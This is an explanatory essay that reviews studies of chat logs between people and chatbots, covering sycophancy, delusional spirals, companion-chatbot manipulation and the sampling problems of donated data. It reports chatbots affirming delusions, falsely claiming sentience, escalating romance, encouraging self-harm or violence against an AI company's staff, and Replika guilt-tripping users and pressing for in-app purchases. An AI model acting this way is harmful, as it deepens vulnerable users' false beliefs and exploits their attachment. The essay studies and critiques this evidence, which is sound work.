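Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, according to the version of their paper published at FAccT 2026, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. The preprint's introduction gives more than 80%, but its chart matches the published figure.

Much of this is mild. Averaged across participants, 65.0% of chatbot messages contain encouragement or affirmation, and 36.3% summarize what the user said. The published summary calls summarizing the user's words the most common kind of sycophancy, but affirmation is much more common in the preprint's counts.

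Most of the codes closest to manipulation are much rarer. Chatbots claimed a unique connection with the user in 7.7% of messages and dismissed counterevidence in 2.7%. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, but this is one of the codes the LLM annotator applied poorly.

More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, show what the study calls signs of delusion. This category is broader than false belief. It includes treating the chatbot as a person and talking about AI "awakening." For some behaviors, the study has matching codes for both sides of the conversation:

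| Behavior | Chatbot messages | User messages |
|---|---|---|
| Raises metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Claims or assumes that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Expresses platonic affinity | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |

The chatbots endorsed delusions at nearly twice the rate users did, which suggests they did more than occasionally go along with them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because chatbots usually write much longer messages (in Brooks's case, more than ten times as many words), and a longer message is more likely to contain a sentence that fits a code.

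The preprint reports in one place that all 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The two counts are compatible because all 19 logs contain at least one user message coded as romantic interest, and 15 contain at least five. The higher threshold is safer, since a single coded message could easily be an annotator's mistake.

Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré says they did so in all 19, perhaps because the researchers also write that every user saw a chatbot misrepresent its sentience or its abilities.

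### Did romance and claims of sentience keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot doing the same within the next three messages rose by a factor of 7.4, and the odds of it claiming or implying that it was sentient rose by a factor of 3.9. These odds ratios are easy to mistake for ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of a romantic message rose from 30% to 76%, for example, the odds would rise 7.4-fold, from 0.43 to 3.17, but the chance itself would be only about two and a half times as high.

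The baseline also inflates the figure. The researchers compare what follows a user's romantic message with the rate across all the logs, including those with little or no romance. Most of the romantic messages come from a few very long romantic chats, so a user's declaration of love mainly identifies logs in which the chatbot was already writing love messages. Comparing messages within each person's log would probably give a smaller number. It would also help to know who first raised the subject and whether the user had asked for a love story.

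The researchers also report that conversations last more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. For chatbot messages that misrepresent sentience, the preprint's text gives an increase of more than 50%, though Moore told Harrison Dupré that conversations tended to be about twice as long after these messages too. The numbers come from a separate regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

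In a conversation, e^β₁ times as many messages remain after a message with the code as after one without it. If β₁ is 0.69, for instance, about twice as many remain.

The problem is that the regression adjusts for the fraction of the conversation completed. At any given fraction, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through, for example, 40 messages remain in a conversation of 80 and 400 in a conversation of 800. The regression therefore shows, in effect, that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

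Romance could predict longer conversations in the regression even if it had no effect on how long people stayed. If a chatbot tends to become romantic around message 300 because intimacy takes time to build, romantic messages will appear mostly in conversations at least that long. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that topics such as romance could promote heavy use or result from it.

A better analysis would take conversations by the same person that had all reached, say, message 50, and compare how much longer they continued with and without a romantic reply by that point. Even this wouldn't show that romantic replies prolong conversations, because a user in the mood for romance might both invite the reply and stay longer.

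The study also has no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots as heavily but came to no harm. If their conversations contained just as many declarations of love and claims of sentience, such messages wouldn't explain why only some people were harmed.

Moore told Patriquin that one begins to think chatbots have "sort of discovered the strategy" of talking about feelings to make people stay. Andrea Vallone, safety research lead at OpenAI, told the Times that the company optimizes ChatGPT for retention, meaning that people return regularly, rather than for hours of continuous use. A log can't settle a question about intent. The correlation with conversation length is also very weak evidence, because one would expect about the same correlation whether or not chatbots prolonged conversations by manipulation.

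### Replies to people in crisis

Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages that the researchers checked by hand. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases (about seven).

The preprint gives conflicting figures for how the chatbot responded to the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts toward others. According to the text, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, but the caption of the relevant chart gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. The text seems to be wrong, since the published summary by Moore and colleagues gives the same figures as the caption. By those figures, the chatbot encouraged violence in response to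 about 28 of the 82 messages and neither encouraged nor discouraged it in at least half of the cases.

In one exchange, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, and then, if he still wanted to "burn them," do it with her beside him. This reply is clearly dangerous under the coding rules.

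The overall rate is less certain because people confirmed only three of the ten sampled flags for facilitating violence. The flags are probably more accurate for replies that follow a real threat, but the true rate could still be well below a third.

The cases also come from few people. Only two of the 19 participants wrote five or more messages with violent thoughts, and only three wrote five or more with suicidal thoughts. The percentages may largely describe how chatbots behaved in a handful of relationships, where earlier conversation would have shaped every reply. They don't estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people in crisis generally, though even a few such replies show that the safeguards can fail.

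### Who influences whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and many of the same researchers, uses the order of messages to examine whether chatbots, as well as users, drove the delusions. It draws on 390,447 messages from 19 people, evidently almost the same collection, so it isn't independent evidence. An LLM annotator labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. In the paper's model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this effect weakens with every turn.

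There are four pathways. The chatbot can influence the user (the study calls this reinforcement), and the user can influence the chatbot (mirroring). Users can also influence their own later messages (entrenchment), as can the chatbot (self-consistency). With H for the human and C for the chatbot, the model is:

log-odds that a user message endorses a delusion = α(H) + β(CH) × z(CH) + β(HH) × z(HH)

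log-odds that a chatbot message endorses a delusion = α(C) + β(HC) × z(HC) + β(CC) × z(CC)

In each pair of letters, the source of the influence comes first, so CH is the chatbot's influence on the human. Each α is a speaker's baseline tendency, each z is the push that has built up along a pathway, and each β sets how much that push counts. The α and β values vary from one participant to another. At each turn, the model updates z like this:

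new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages from the source)

The decay rate, λ, differs between pathways, and a push loses half its strength every ln(2)/λ turns, where a turn is a message by the speaker being influenced. All z values return to zero when a new conversation starts.

The table shows the average push along each pathway and how often it was strong enough to raise the odds of a delusional message by certain amounts. The last column shows for how many of the speaker's later messages the push stayed detectably correlated with its earlier level.

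| Pathway | Average push (log-odds) | Odds up at least 1.65 times | Odds up at least 7.39 times | Persistence (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 30.3% of messages | 0.8% | 9 |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 4 |
| User to self | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% | 10 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.09 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 17 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and lasted longer. After n turns, a single message's remaining push is β × e^(−λn). The chatbot's push on the user therefore overtakes the user's push on the chatbot when

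n = ln(β(HC) / β(CH)) / (λ(HC) − λ(CH))

In the fitted model, the chatbot's push on the user overtakes the user's push on the chatbot after about two turns. In an example with invented numbers, the user's push starts at a strength (β) of 2 and halves every turn, while the chatbot's starts at 0.7 and halves every four turns. After one turn, the user's push is 1.0 and the chatbot's is 0.59. After two turns, both are about 0.5, and after three, the user's is 0.25 and the chatbot's is 0.42.

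Influence that decays more slowly also builds up more over repeated messages. If one party endorses the delusion at every turn, its total influence on the other levels off at β / (e^λ − 1). With the same invented numbers, that total is 2.0 for the user and 3.7 for the chatbot, even though each chatbot message starts out much weaker. In the real data, the chatbot's average influence on users was also larger than users' influence on the chatbot (0.38 compared with 0.24), but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The evidence that the chatbot's influence lasts longer is stronger than the evidence that it is larger overall.

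The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. A language model continues the text it is given, so once it has endorsed an idea, it is likely to keep endorsing it. Brooks's experience fits this. After weeks of conversation, ChatGPT still insisted the work was sound, but Google's Gemini, when first given a description of the same ideas, put the chance they were true at close to zero. *The Dynamics of Delusion* therefore argues that tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after going wrong. DelusionEval, the test by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), starts from real transcripts.

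The study refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on users to test whether including it improved predictions. The full model predicted the messages substantially better, meaning that the chatbot's messages helped forecast the user's next message beyond what the user's own earlier messages could. Economists call this Granger causality, though it is a finding about prediction rather than causation.

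A chatbot's reply can help predict a user's next message without causing it. For example, a user who hasn't slept for three nights may be growing more convinced of a theory. The yes-or-no label on each message doesn't record how convinced the user is, but the chatbot's reply may reflect it by sounding more excited as the user gets more excited. The reply would then help predict the next message even if the user would have written the same thing after a dull answer.

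Mistakes in the labels could have a similar effect. In a test sample, people confirmed only two-thirds of the user messages that the annotator flagged as delusional. When the annotator misses a delusional message, the chatbot's reply may still carry information about what the user wrote, and the model will attribute that information to the chatbot. The annotator also reads the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might make it more likely to label the user's next message delusional too. The study acknowledges that its model treats the labels as error-free.

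The model probably also misses some real influence because it resets at the start of each conversation, even where ChatGPT's memory carried something over. It covers only messages that endorse a delusion, so it can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. An experiment could show this, but researchers can't ethically draw people into weeks of delusion. The study makes it harder to believe that these chatbots were passive listeners, but it doesn't establish how much difference they made.

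### What users say about it afterwards

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. Many started with practical tasks, such as productivity or creative work, and gradually moved to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. They described developing complicated theories with a chatbot that strongly validated them, and some described treating it as an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was sentient, and some formed unintended romantic attachments.

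All of this matches the logs. Moore and colleagues say that the interviews corroborate the logs and that many of the interviewees also took part in their study. Because the two groups overlap, the agreement is good evidence that the logs are genuine and that the researchers understood them, but weak evidence about anyone outside this small group.

The interviews mainly add information about what happened outside the chats. People described losing sleep and money and straining their relationships. Some publicized their AI-assisted work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents.

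The interviews are weaker evidence about causes. Yang and colleagues list users' vulnerabilities and circumstances as possible contributing factors, alongside the chatbot's behavior. The interviewees had also already concluded that they had been in an AI-induced spiral, which would affect what they remembered and how they explained it. James understood his own conversations differently after reading a few paragraphs about someone else's, and he would have given a very different account if interviewed the day before.

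## What do conversations donated or posted by other users show?

The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had already come to harm, so their conversations can't show how chatbots treat other users. Some researchers have instead paid regular users of companion chatbots for their logs, without asking whether anything had gone wrong. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a revised version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Its users talk to characters that they or others have created, including romantic partners, therapists and figures from fiction.

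Of the people surveyed, 237 also donated conversations for an extra $20. Everyone had used the site for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. The donated logs contain 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. That is more messages than Moore and colleagues had, from about twelve times as many people.

### What the logs showed that the survey missed

In the survey, 11.8% of respondents picked companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. In the logs, 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

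These figures can all be true, because a person can use Character.AI mainly for fun and still tell a character about a bad day. The log measure is also easy to meet, since one qualifying session was enough and the average donor had about twenty sessions. It also includes some romantic role-play, which may just be fiction that the user enjoys writing. People probably underreport companionship, but by less than the gap between 11.8% and 92.9% suggests.

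Another of the paper's figures looks wrong. The paper reports that 47.8% of donors who hadn't picked companionship as their main use had at least one companionship conversation. That fits the overall figure of 92.9% only if about 86% of donors had picked companionship, but the paper's percentages for entertainment users imply that 156 of the 237 donors (66%) had picked entertainment instead.

The researchers also had language models label the sessions by topic. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and role-play involving illicit or taboo scenarios in 30.7%. Among the conversations in which users disclosed the most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

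A manipulative reply could do a lot of damage in conversations like these, but the study measured what people talked about, not how the characters answered. A session in which a character begs a lonely user not to log off would probably count as emotional support, and so would one in which a character persuades the user to phone their sister. The main analysis has no code for manipulation or sycophancy, so it gives no estimate of how often Character.AI's characters manipulated these users.

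### Companionship and well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six survey questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. They tested whether people who used chatbots for companionship scored lower than others who used chatbots just as intensively, adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used the site.

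| How the researchers identified companionship use | How common it was | Association with well-being (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason picked in the survey | 11.8% of respondents | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Respondent's description of the relationship | 51.0% of respondents | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Share of companionship sessions in the log | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

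The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the first two measures are yes or no and the third is a proportion. All three are negative, however, including the one from the logs, which doesn't depend on how people see themselves. (That estimate includes a statistical correction for who chose to donate.)

The association doesn't show that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy. Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have few friends would score badly on these whatever the chatbot did. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to pick companionship as their main use. The survey ran only once, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the companionship use or the low well-being came first.

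More intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being in the survey data but not in the log analysis. The negative association between companionship and well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them, but only in the analysis that used the single-choice survey question. These secondary results are therefore less certain than the ones in the table.

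Surveying the same people twice gives better evidence about what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots. It concludes that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being, and that reduced contact with other people accounts for this. But almost two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and another factor, such as depression, could lead people both to see their friends less and to talk to chatbots more.

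Even if chatbot companionship reduces human contact, a survey can't show whether the user prefers the chatbot or the chatbot discourages them from going out. Logs can help distinguish these cases. *RealCompanion* (2026), which uses ten people's real conversations with a companion chatbot, found that the chatbot opened the exchange on 217 of 430 days of conversation. An opening message might ask how a job interview went or complain about being left alone all day. Only the complaint would be manipulative, and the count doesn't separate the two kinds of message.

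### One set of donors, two counts of transcripts

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI. They paid participants $5 for the survey and a $15 bonus for sharing a chat history, mainly to verify that they used these products. Participants could also prove this with a screenshot of their companion's avatar. In all, 167 participants shared chat records.

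Two later papers reanalyze these records but describe them so differently that readers could easily mistake them for separate collections. Nguyen and colleagues start with 155 transcripts from 130 users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* starts with 553 transcripts, 496 of them from Character.AI.

The number of users is consistent with the original 167, because Nguyen and colleagues report that 37 of those people supplied only screenshots, and excluding them leaves 130. The number of transcripts is harder to explain because Hwang and colleagues count people, not transcripts.

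The counts most likely differ because the two teams divided the same files differently. A Character.AI user may have chats with dozens of characters, which one team could count separately and the other could combine into a single history. The larger count may also include the screenshots. Both papers draw on the same pool of donors, so findings they share are not independent confirmation.

It's also unclear how much time the records cover. Hwang and colleagues write that 139 of the 167 donors supplied records spanning more than a month. But Nguyen and colleagues found usable dates in 63 people's files, and half of those files covered about two and a half hours or less. Some files may have incomplete dates, but many of these logs could be too short to show a relationship developing.

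### Signs of overreliance and visible harm

Nguyen and colleagues found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 72 (63.2%) of the 114 transcripts that weren't purely storytelling. They define emotional overreliance as depending on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgment.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common signs are ordinary things to do with a product sold as a companion. Users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its experiences, in 58 of the 72 transcripts, and told it about their private lives in 35. Nguyen and colleagues don't regard either behavior as harmful in itself.

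More worrying signs of overreliance were less common. Users depended on the chatbot for comfort in 16 transcripts and let it judge their feelings or relationships for them in 13. In five, they said it met their needs in a way nobody else could. Overall, 9.8% of users' messages showed at least one sign of overreliance.

Nguyen and colleagues found observable harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. The sample was small, so by chance alone the true rate among similar donors could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. They counted a harm only if it appeared in the conversation and was meaningfully linked to the chatbot, so distress over a dying parent didn't qualify unless the chatbot made it worse. The figure also excludes users who were harmed but never mentioned it to the chatbot.

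Most of the coded harms were bad feelings or dependency, and the chatbot's behavior behind them varied a great deal:

- A man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. He was furious that it wasn't listening.
- A woman became upset after her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one.
- A user whose romantic companion had offered steady support and admiration felt guilty for not making more time for it.
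- In a fictional breakup, a chatbot playing the user's former partner kept seeking attention and reassurance.

The first reply was inept, and the second was probably good advice. In the third, the user felt the sort of guilt that a manipulative companion might try to cause, but the companion had apparently only been kind. The fourth comes closest to manipulation, but the user was taking part in a story about a painful breakup, where a clingy former partner is an ordinary character.

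The 10.5% therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots manipulate users, because a chatbot can upset someone without manipulating them and could manipulate someone who stayed cheerful.

### How the chatbots tend to answer distress

*When Chatbots Accommodate* examines the chatbots' replies directly. The researchers sorted each user message into one of five types: distress with an outside cause, distress from within, a request for help with a personal problem, a statement of a significant belief, or none of these. They sorted each reply into seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and a combined category for pushback, boundary-setting and referral to outside help.

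They then estimated each chatbot's tendencies with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and a system learns behavior that earns it. The inverse method starts with the behavior and looks for rewards that would make it likely.

First, the researchers count how often each type of user message follows each combination of message and reply. For example, they count how often a user who received advice about a problem at work went on to express more distress. Next, they give every combination of message type s and reply type a an unknown reward, R(s, a). The total value of a reply, Q, includes what is likely to follow it:

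Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + expected value of the rest of the conversation after that reply

The method turns these values into probabilities:

probability of reply a after message s = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, b) over all reply types b)

A computer adjusts the rewards until the model produces each combination about as often as the real chatbot did. In a simplified example, the only two possible replies are a follow-up question, with a value of 1, and advice, with a value of 0. The model then predicts a question e / (e + 1) of the time, or about 73%, and advice the other 27%.

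Despite the word "reward", the result can't be read as the goal the company trained the chatbot to pursue, because many different goals would lead to the same replies. A chatbot's replies also depend on its system prompt, its safety filters and, on Character.AI, the description of the character. The researchers say the method can't recover a training objective from transcripts.

The model produces something close to a table of how often each type of reply follows each type of message. On conversations the researchers had set aside for testing, it predicted replies about as well overall as a smoothed table of frequencies. It did better than the table in rare situations, where there are few examples to count. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply did better than either, so the chatbots were responding to more than the type of the latest message.

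The three chatbots in the study responded differently to distress. When users expressed distress from within, the study's own GPT-4.1 chatbot gave advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its results average over 112 characters. When users asked for help, all three mostly gave practical support.

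The GPT-4.1 results come from Hwang and colleagues' four-week experiment and the others from donated logs, so some of the differences may reflect the people or the setting. Hwang and colleagues found that by the third week, participants' views of the plain study chatbot had begun to move closer to their views of their own companions. This finding makes the experiment more relevant to real companionship, but it is about how people perceived the chatbot, not how the chatbot behaved.

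GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on. When users expressed distress from within, the probability of a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Pushback, boundary-setting and referrals, counted together, rose by about 4 points a week, but only 8% of those replies challenged what the user had said. If anything, the chatbot became less engaged with distressed users over time, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that keeps users talking.

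The study also made exploratory comparisons between groups of users. GPT-4.1 asked people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness fewer questions about external troubles, while Replika asked such people more questions about internal distress. Only five group differences remained significant under the strictest statistical test, and all five concerned the subject of the conversation rather than the kind of person.

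None of the study's seven types of reply is manipulation. Agreement with a belief may be sycophantic or honest. The study treats follow-up questions as a good sign because they can help distressed people think through a problem, but they are also an easy way to keep someone typing. "What happened then?" and "You wouldn't leave me wondering, would you?" would probably both count as follow-up questions.

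### Replika screenshots on Reddit

Posted conversations contain clearer examples of manipulation. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on public posts made between March 2017 and March 2023 on the main Reddit forum for Replika users. A different team ran the Character.AI survey. Software extracted the text from screenshots in the posts, producing 35,390 excerpts, each paired with the user's own comment, from 10,149 users.

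This study has a category for manipulation, defined as subtly influencing a user's thoughts, feelings or actions. It includes gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgment), emotional blackmail, deception and persuading people to make in-app purchases. In one example, a user didn't have enough coins to buy their Replika a necklace. Replika asked for one anyway, and the user promised to try. In other cases, Replika expressed jealousy when users mentioned people in their lives.

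The study classifies open pressure as control, a separate category. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me." Some of these messages would also be manipulation in the sense used here, because they exploit the user's attachment. The study classifies Replika's false claims about itself, such as no longer feeling like an AI, as misinformation, but some of them would also be manipulation in this sense.

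The paper gives each category as a share of all harmful cases, and the last column of the table gives each one as a share of all the excerpts.

| Category | Cases | Share of harmful cases | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
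| Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Even these counts are probably somewhat high. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harm in 454, or 22.7%. A language model coded the rest, and the share for the whole collection was 29.3%. A random sample should have about the same rate as the whole collection, so the model seems to have flagged too many excerpts.

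The larger problem is that people choose to post what is funny, touching or shocking. On this forum, they sometimes try to provoke such responses. In one popular challenge, users handed Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. An excerpt usually contains only a few exchanges, so it may not show whether the user had goaded the chatbot earlier. Users angry about a particular issue can also fill a forum with examples of it, as may have happened with Replika's unwanted sexual advances before the company shut down erotic role-play in early 2023.

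Selection could also hide manipulation. Users who post screenshots to complain about a guilt trip have noticed it, but the most effective guilt trips may look like affection to the user. The 1.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often Replika manipulated people, and the true rate could have been higher or lower.

The excerpts show that Replika sent manipulative messages to a fair number of users. They don't support the paper's stronger claim that Replika used these tactics for commercial benefit, because a request for a necklace could come from a sales instruction or from a model imitating romantic conversation. The posts also end in March 2023, and AI models have changed enormously since then.

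*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) also examines real conversations with companion chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, which has the same lead author, cites it as evidence that these chatbots can mirror a user's harmful emotions instead of moderating them. Mirroring can make distress worse, but the chatbot may only be matching the user's tone. It isn't manipulation unless it also bypasses or exploits the user's judgment.

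### Share links and free chat services

Conversations with assistant chatbots mostly become public through share links. For *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for* (2025), The Washington Post used links preserved by the Internet Archive. Reporters downloaded 93,268 conversations and analyzed the 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. People classified 500 of these by topic, and an AI model classified a sample of 2,000. A personal web page titled *chatgpt usage* reproduces the newspaper's methodology.

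In more than one in ten of the chats, people discussed abstract matters, such as their ideas for breakthrough medical treatments or their beliefs about the nature of reality. People who reported delusions discussed similar subjects in their logs, so such conversations aren't confined to people who seek out a support group. But many people enjoy speculating about reality, and a topic label doesn't show whether ChatGPT offered sensible criticism or told the user they were a genius.

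*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same archive for a larger collection of 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 are with ChatGPT, and the rest are with Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Because both projects relied on archived links, their ChatGPT conversations probably overlap a good deal.

Yan and colleagues measured topics, toxic language and whether the chatbot did what the user asked. They did not measure manipulation, and toxicity is a poor substitute for it. A toxicity filter detects language such as insults and threats, and would probably not flag a message such as "I'll just sit here and wait for you, like I always do."

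The researchers argue that shared conversations are more authentic than those in datasets whose users knew others would see their chats. This is true of what people typed, but they chose afterwards which conversations to share. They are likely to share a useful answer, an impressive piece of writing or a ridiculous mistake, and to keep quiet about a chatbot they have fallen in love with. Some will have created a link for one friend without meaning to publish anything.

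WildChat has the reverse problem. Its roughly one million conversations from a free chat service include chats that nobody would have bothered to share, but users knew they were being logged. Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that The Washington Post classified a random sample of 458 WildChat queries. Creative writing and role-play made up 21%, homework help 18%, and search and similar questions 17%. These figures also describe what users wanted, not how the chatbot treated them.

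Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. For the chatbots' messages, it flagged 3.2% and 5.18%. One likely reason for the lower rates in ShareChat is that people don't share conversations that would embarrass them. If so, share links would also tend to miss the intimate conversations in which a chatbot has the most opportunity to exploit someone's feelings.

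Both collections include the chatbots' replies, so researchers could apply a codebook like Moore and colleagues' to them. The average ShareChat conversation has fewer than five turns, so the results would mostly describe short exchanges with assistants rather than long ones like Allan Brooks's three-week conversation with ChatGPT.

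## Who donates, and how far does that distort the findings?

A conversation reaches researchers only if the user keeps a record of it, hears about the study, agrees to take part, and includes it in the logs they donate. People drop out at every stage, sometimes for reasons connected with how the chatbot behaved toward them.

All four filters affected the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible, 1,131 finished the survey, and 237 gave logs for the $20 bonus. Participants needed a month on the site, which excluded people who left after one bad week. They also needed to have used three characters, so someone who had spent a year with only one was ineligible, though such a user might be especially exposed if that character were manipulative.

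The study recruited only through Prolific, a paid survey site. Zhang and colleagues think that requiring a Chrome extension favored people comfortable with computers. Donors chose which conversations to share and could redact them, so someone could collect the bonus while withholding embarrassing chats.

The effects of the first three filters multiply. Suppose harmed users are half as likely as others to have kept their logs, 20 times as likely to hear of a study because a support group tells them about it, and five times as likely to agree. They would then be 50 times as likely to donate (0.5 × 20 × 5). If the study instead recruited through a survey site, harmed users might be no more likely than others to hear about it, and shame might make them half as likely to agree. They would then be a quarter as likely to donate (0.5 × 1 × 0.5).

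### Who is missing

Donated logs can easily over-represent dramatic cases, because researchers who ask for harmful experiences will mostly attract people who have had them. Twelve of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants came through a support group. But some of the worst cases are among the hardest to collect.

People who still believe what a chatbot led them to believe have no reason to report harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes about 50 cases in which users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs and appeared to act on them. Some ended relationships or lost money. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they probably wouldn't think an invitation to people harmed by a chatbot applied to them. Someone in love with a companion chatbot may also refuse to donate because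 it feels like a betrayal, or because researchers might use the log to argue for changing the chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues enrolled only adults, but 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice by autumn 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most had told nobody, so a parent who might help a child donate a log may not know it exists.

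People who have died can't donate their chat logs. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Researchers can see a log like hers only if relatives know where to look and decide to share what they find. This does sometimes happen, as one of the 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' study had died.

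### How donors differed from other users

Because everyone in Zhang and colleagues' study answered the survey first, the researchers could compare the 237 donors with the 894 people who kept their logs. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of donating with the others held constant. The table gives the main results. Each figure is for a one-unit increase on the study's own scale, except those for being single and for using chatbots mainly for companionship, which are yes-or-no answers.

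| Characteristic | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) | Odds of donating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.72) | 1.49 |
| Discloses more to chatbots | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.57) | 1.46 |
| Has used the site longer | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.42) | 1.28 |
| Uses chatbots mainly for companionship | −0.02 (−0.51 to 0.44) | 0.98 |
| Higher well-being | −0.19 (−0.32 to −0.07) | 0.83 |
| Uses chatbots more intensively | −0.57 (−0.75 to −0.38) | 0.57 |

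The paper contradicts itself on whether donors used chatbots more intensively. Its text says they did, but the regression coefficient is clearly negative, and the table's caption also says that intensive users were less likely to donate. The text is more likely to be a mistake than a description of a simple comparison of averages, because it cites this same regression. A simple comparison could give the opposite result to the regression, since people who use chatbots intensively may also disclose more.

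Donors were therefore unhappier than similar people who didn't donate, and more open with chatbots, but they used chatbots less intensively. Their openness would tend to make emotional conversations overrepresented in the collection. With too few intensive users, the collection would also tend to miss patterns that build up over hundreds of hours, such as a companion chatbot that pleads with the user every night.

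Using chatbots mainly for companionship made no detectable difference to the odds of donating. This isn't much reassurance, because the confidence interval runs from 40% lower odds to 55% higher.

### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues adjusted their log analyses with a Heckman selection model, which has two equations. The selection equation predicts who donates:

donation score = γ₀ + γ₁ × time on the site + γ₂ × male + γ₃ × non-binary + γ₄ × age + γ₅ × single + u

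In the model, a person donates if this score is above zero. The outcome equation predicts well-being, but the researchers can estimate it only for donors, because they need a log to measure companionship use:

well-being = β₀ + β₁ × share of sessions that are companionship + β₂ × intensity + the same five characteristics, each with its own β + ε

The terms u and ε stand for everything the equations leave out. A bad month, for instance, might lower someone's well-being and also make them want somebody to read their chats. In that case u and ε are related, and an ordinary regression on donors alone can give wrong answers. If u and ε follow a joint normal distribution, and u has a standard deviation of 1, the average ε among donors with a predicted score of z is:

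average ε = ρ × σ × λ(z), where λ(z) = φ(z) / Φ(z)

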